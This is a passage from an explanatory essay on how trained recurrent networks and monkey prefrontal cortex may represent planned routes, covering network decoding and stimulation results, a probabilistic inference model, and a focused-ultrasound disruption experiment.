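The model's designers chose these connections by hand, so they also trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units to see what would develop. Each network received a 4 × 4 maze in which every location had a different random reward at each of six steps. It learned to copy the moves of an optimal agent. It was trained to predict only the next move, so nothing required it to represent later locations in a readable form. The network saw the rewards during an initial planning period and then had to act without seeing them again.

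The researchers trained linear classifiers to decode the agent's future locations from its hidden state. They held out all the trials in which the agent was at a particular square, trained on the rest, and tested on the held-out trials, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning where agents usually go from each square. The classifiers worked both before the agent started moving and along the way. A classifier trained to decode the location two steps ahead at one point in the trial also worked at other points, as expected if the plan shifts down one group per move.

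They compared this with an agent that chooses equally good moves without storing a route. Its "activity" contains its location, the time, and the exact long-run value of every location at every time. Finding the route requires picking the best neighbouring square, then the best neighbour of that, and so on. As with a network trained only to reproduce a map, the information determines the whole route, but a linear decoder would have to do much of the computation needed to extract it. The trained networks' representations of future locations looked more like those in the spacetime attractor, where each future location has its own pattern.

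The researchers found further support in the network's weights. They identified the directions in the network's activity that represented each location at each step, and measured how strongly these directions influenced one another. The pattern of influence between neighbouring steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the moves the maze allowed, and 0.72 with the moves other mazes allowed. The second figure is high because all mazes on the same small grid have much in common, so the difference between the two figures matters more than the 0.91.

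In another test, they gave a network two good routes, and it settled on the slightly better one. Weakly stimulating the activity for a location on the other route changed nothing, but stronger stimulation switched the whole plan to that route, including steps they had not stimulated. When they stopped, the network returned to the better route. The Sokoban agent behaved similarly when researchers marked one square or forced a poor plan on it. In the hand-built model, by contrast, the worse route could persist, so the trained networks seem better at escaping poor plans.

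Together, the decoding, weight and stimulation results make a strong case that these networks form routes and evaluate them by where they lead, without simulating them one after another. But this depends on the network's size and task. Networks with fewer than about 300 units didn't develop the full representation and performed worse. Networks trained to reach a fixed or moving goal learned to do so, but didn't reliably develop decodable representations of future locations. An agent can therefore navigate well without this kind of plan, and an animal may not need one for a simple maze.

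### The same idea as probabilistic inference

Donnarumma and colleagues model the monkeys' maze task in a closely related way. A higher level chooses the cursor's moves and a lower level carries them out. The higher level has 60 simulated neurons, four for each of five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) at each of three steps. Other units represent the cursor's location. At first, the model gives no move a high probability. After it receives the goal as input, units for neighbouring steps exchange messages until their probabilities are consistent.

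In one simulated maze, the right route is up, left, left. Walls block left and right at the first step, so activity for those moves falls immediately. Units for up and down compete at the first step, left and right at the second, and up, left and right at the third. The first move becomes clear soonest, and the units for all three correct moves eventually stay active together, like the neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

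The researchers describe this pattern as emerging from inference, but they built the model with a separate set of neurons for each step, so its similarity to the recordings is partly a design choice. The competition between moves and the order in which the model settles them do emerge, and a recording could check both. If activity for the rejected moves rose and then fell before the monkey moved, that would suggest that the monkey was considering alternatives. Finding only the final three moves would be as consistent with recalling a stored sequence as with planning. The spacetime attractor makes many of the same predictions, so such a recording might not distinguish the two models, but it could help to distinguish both from simple recall.

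### Disrupting evaluation with ultrasound

Researchers have to disturb activity in a brain region to find out whether a monkey's choices depend on it. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) did this with focused ultrasound, which can alter activity deep in the brain without surgery.

In the first stage of their task, a monkey chooses between two patches of moving dots. In the second, it judges which way the dots in the chosen patch are moving. In one patch, the movement is hard to see on some trials, but a correct answer always earns juice. In the other, the movement is obvious, but a correct answer earns juice only some of the time, and the number of dots indicates the odds. To choose well, the monkey has to compare its chance of getting a difficult judgement right with the odds of a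 reward for an easy one. The dots change direction before the second stage, so the monkey can't work out the answer in advance.

Brain scans linked the two predictions to different parts of the prefrontal cortex. Activity in area 45a tracked the monkey's chance of making the difficult judgement correctly, and activity in area 47/12o tracked the odds attached to the easy one. Area 45a did this even when the monkey then rejected the difficult patch, so the brain seems to have evaluated both options.

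The researchers then applied ultrasound to one area or the other, on both sides of the brain, before the monkeys did the task. They ran 80 sessions with three monkeys, including control sessions with no ultrasound or with ultrasound aimed at an unrelated area. When they disrupted area 45a, the chance of success no longer made the monkeys more likely to choose the difficult patch. When they disrupted area 47/12o, the odds on the easy patch had less influence on the monkeys' choice. Neither disruption affected how well the monkeys judged the movement in the second stage, so they could still see the dots and do the task.

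This is causal evidence that predicted outcomes guide choices and that separate areas contribute to different predictions. The effect of disrupting area 45a is harder to interpret, because the monkeys then avoided the difficult patch most when they were likely to succeed. If the disruption had only removed information about the chance of success, that information should have stopped affecting their choices, but its effect reversed. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the monkeys became averse to an option they could no longer assess. That would make them choose it less on the easier trials, where they had previously favoured it, but change little on the hardest ones. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the ultrasound altered a preference as well as a prediction.

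When both options had obvious movement and differed only in their odds, disrupting area 47/12o made choices worse than in control sessions, and disrupting area 45a had no significant effect. But the effects of the two disruptions did not differ significantly, so these results don't show that only one of the areas matters.

The experiment examined planning only one stage ahead. The monkeys didn't have to put together a sequence of moves, so the results can't show whether either area represents a route like the one in the maze recordings.

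Ultrasound is also much less precise than the interventions possible in artificial networks. The two targets were 12.5 millimetres apart, and their different effects suggest that the disruption spread less far than that, but even a few millimetres of cortex contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. In Leela, researchers could remove a single attention weight, and in the Sokoban agent they could change the activations at particular squares. They could also choose the exact step of the computation at which to intervene. Miyamoto and colleagues stimulated each monkey once before the session, so the effect had to last through the trials that followed.

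The ultrasound experiment is more like erasing HRM's whole hidden state. But the erasure damaged HRM's answers in general, while the ultrasound changed how the monkeys used one prediction and left their later judgements intact. The ultrasound's effect was more selective than the size of the intervention would suggest, because different parts of the brain do different jobs.

A closer equivalent of the Sokoban experiments would be to insert a step into a monkey's plan. The spacetime attractor model predicts that if researchers used light to activate the prefrontal neurons that represent being at a certain square in two moves, the animal would tend to pass through that square on its second move, and not on its first or third. The activity of the neurons for the other steps should also change so that the steps form a connected route. If it didn't, the stimulated neurons might only be pushing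 the animal towards that square.
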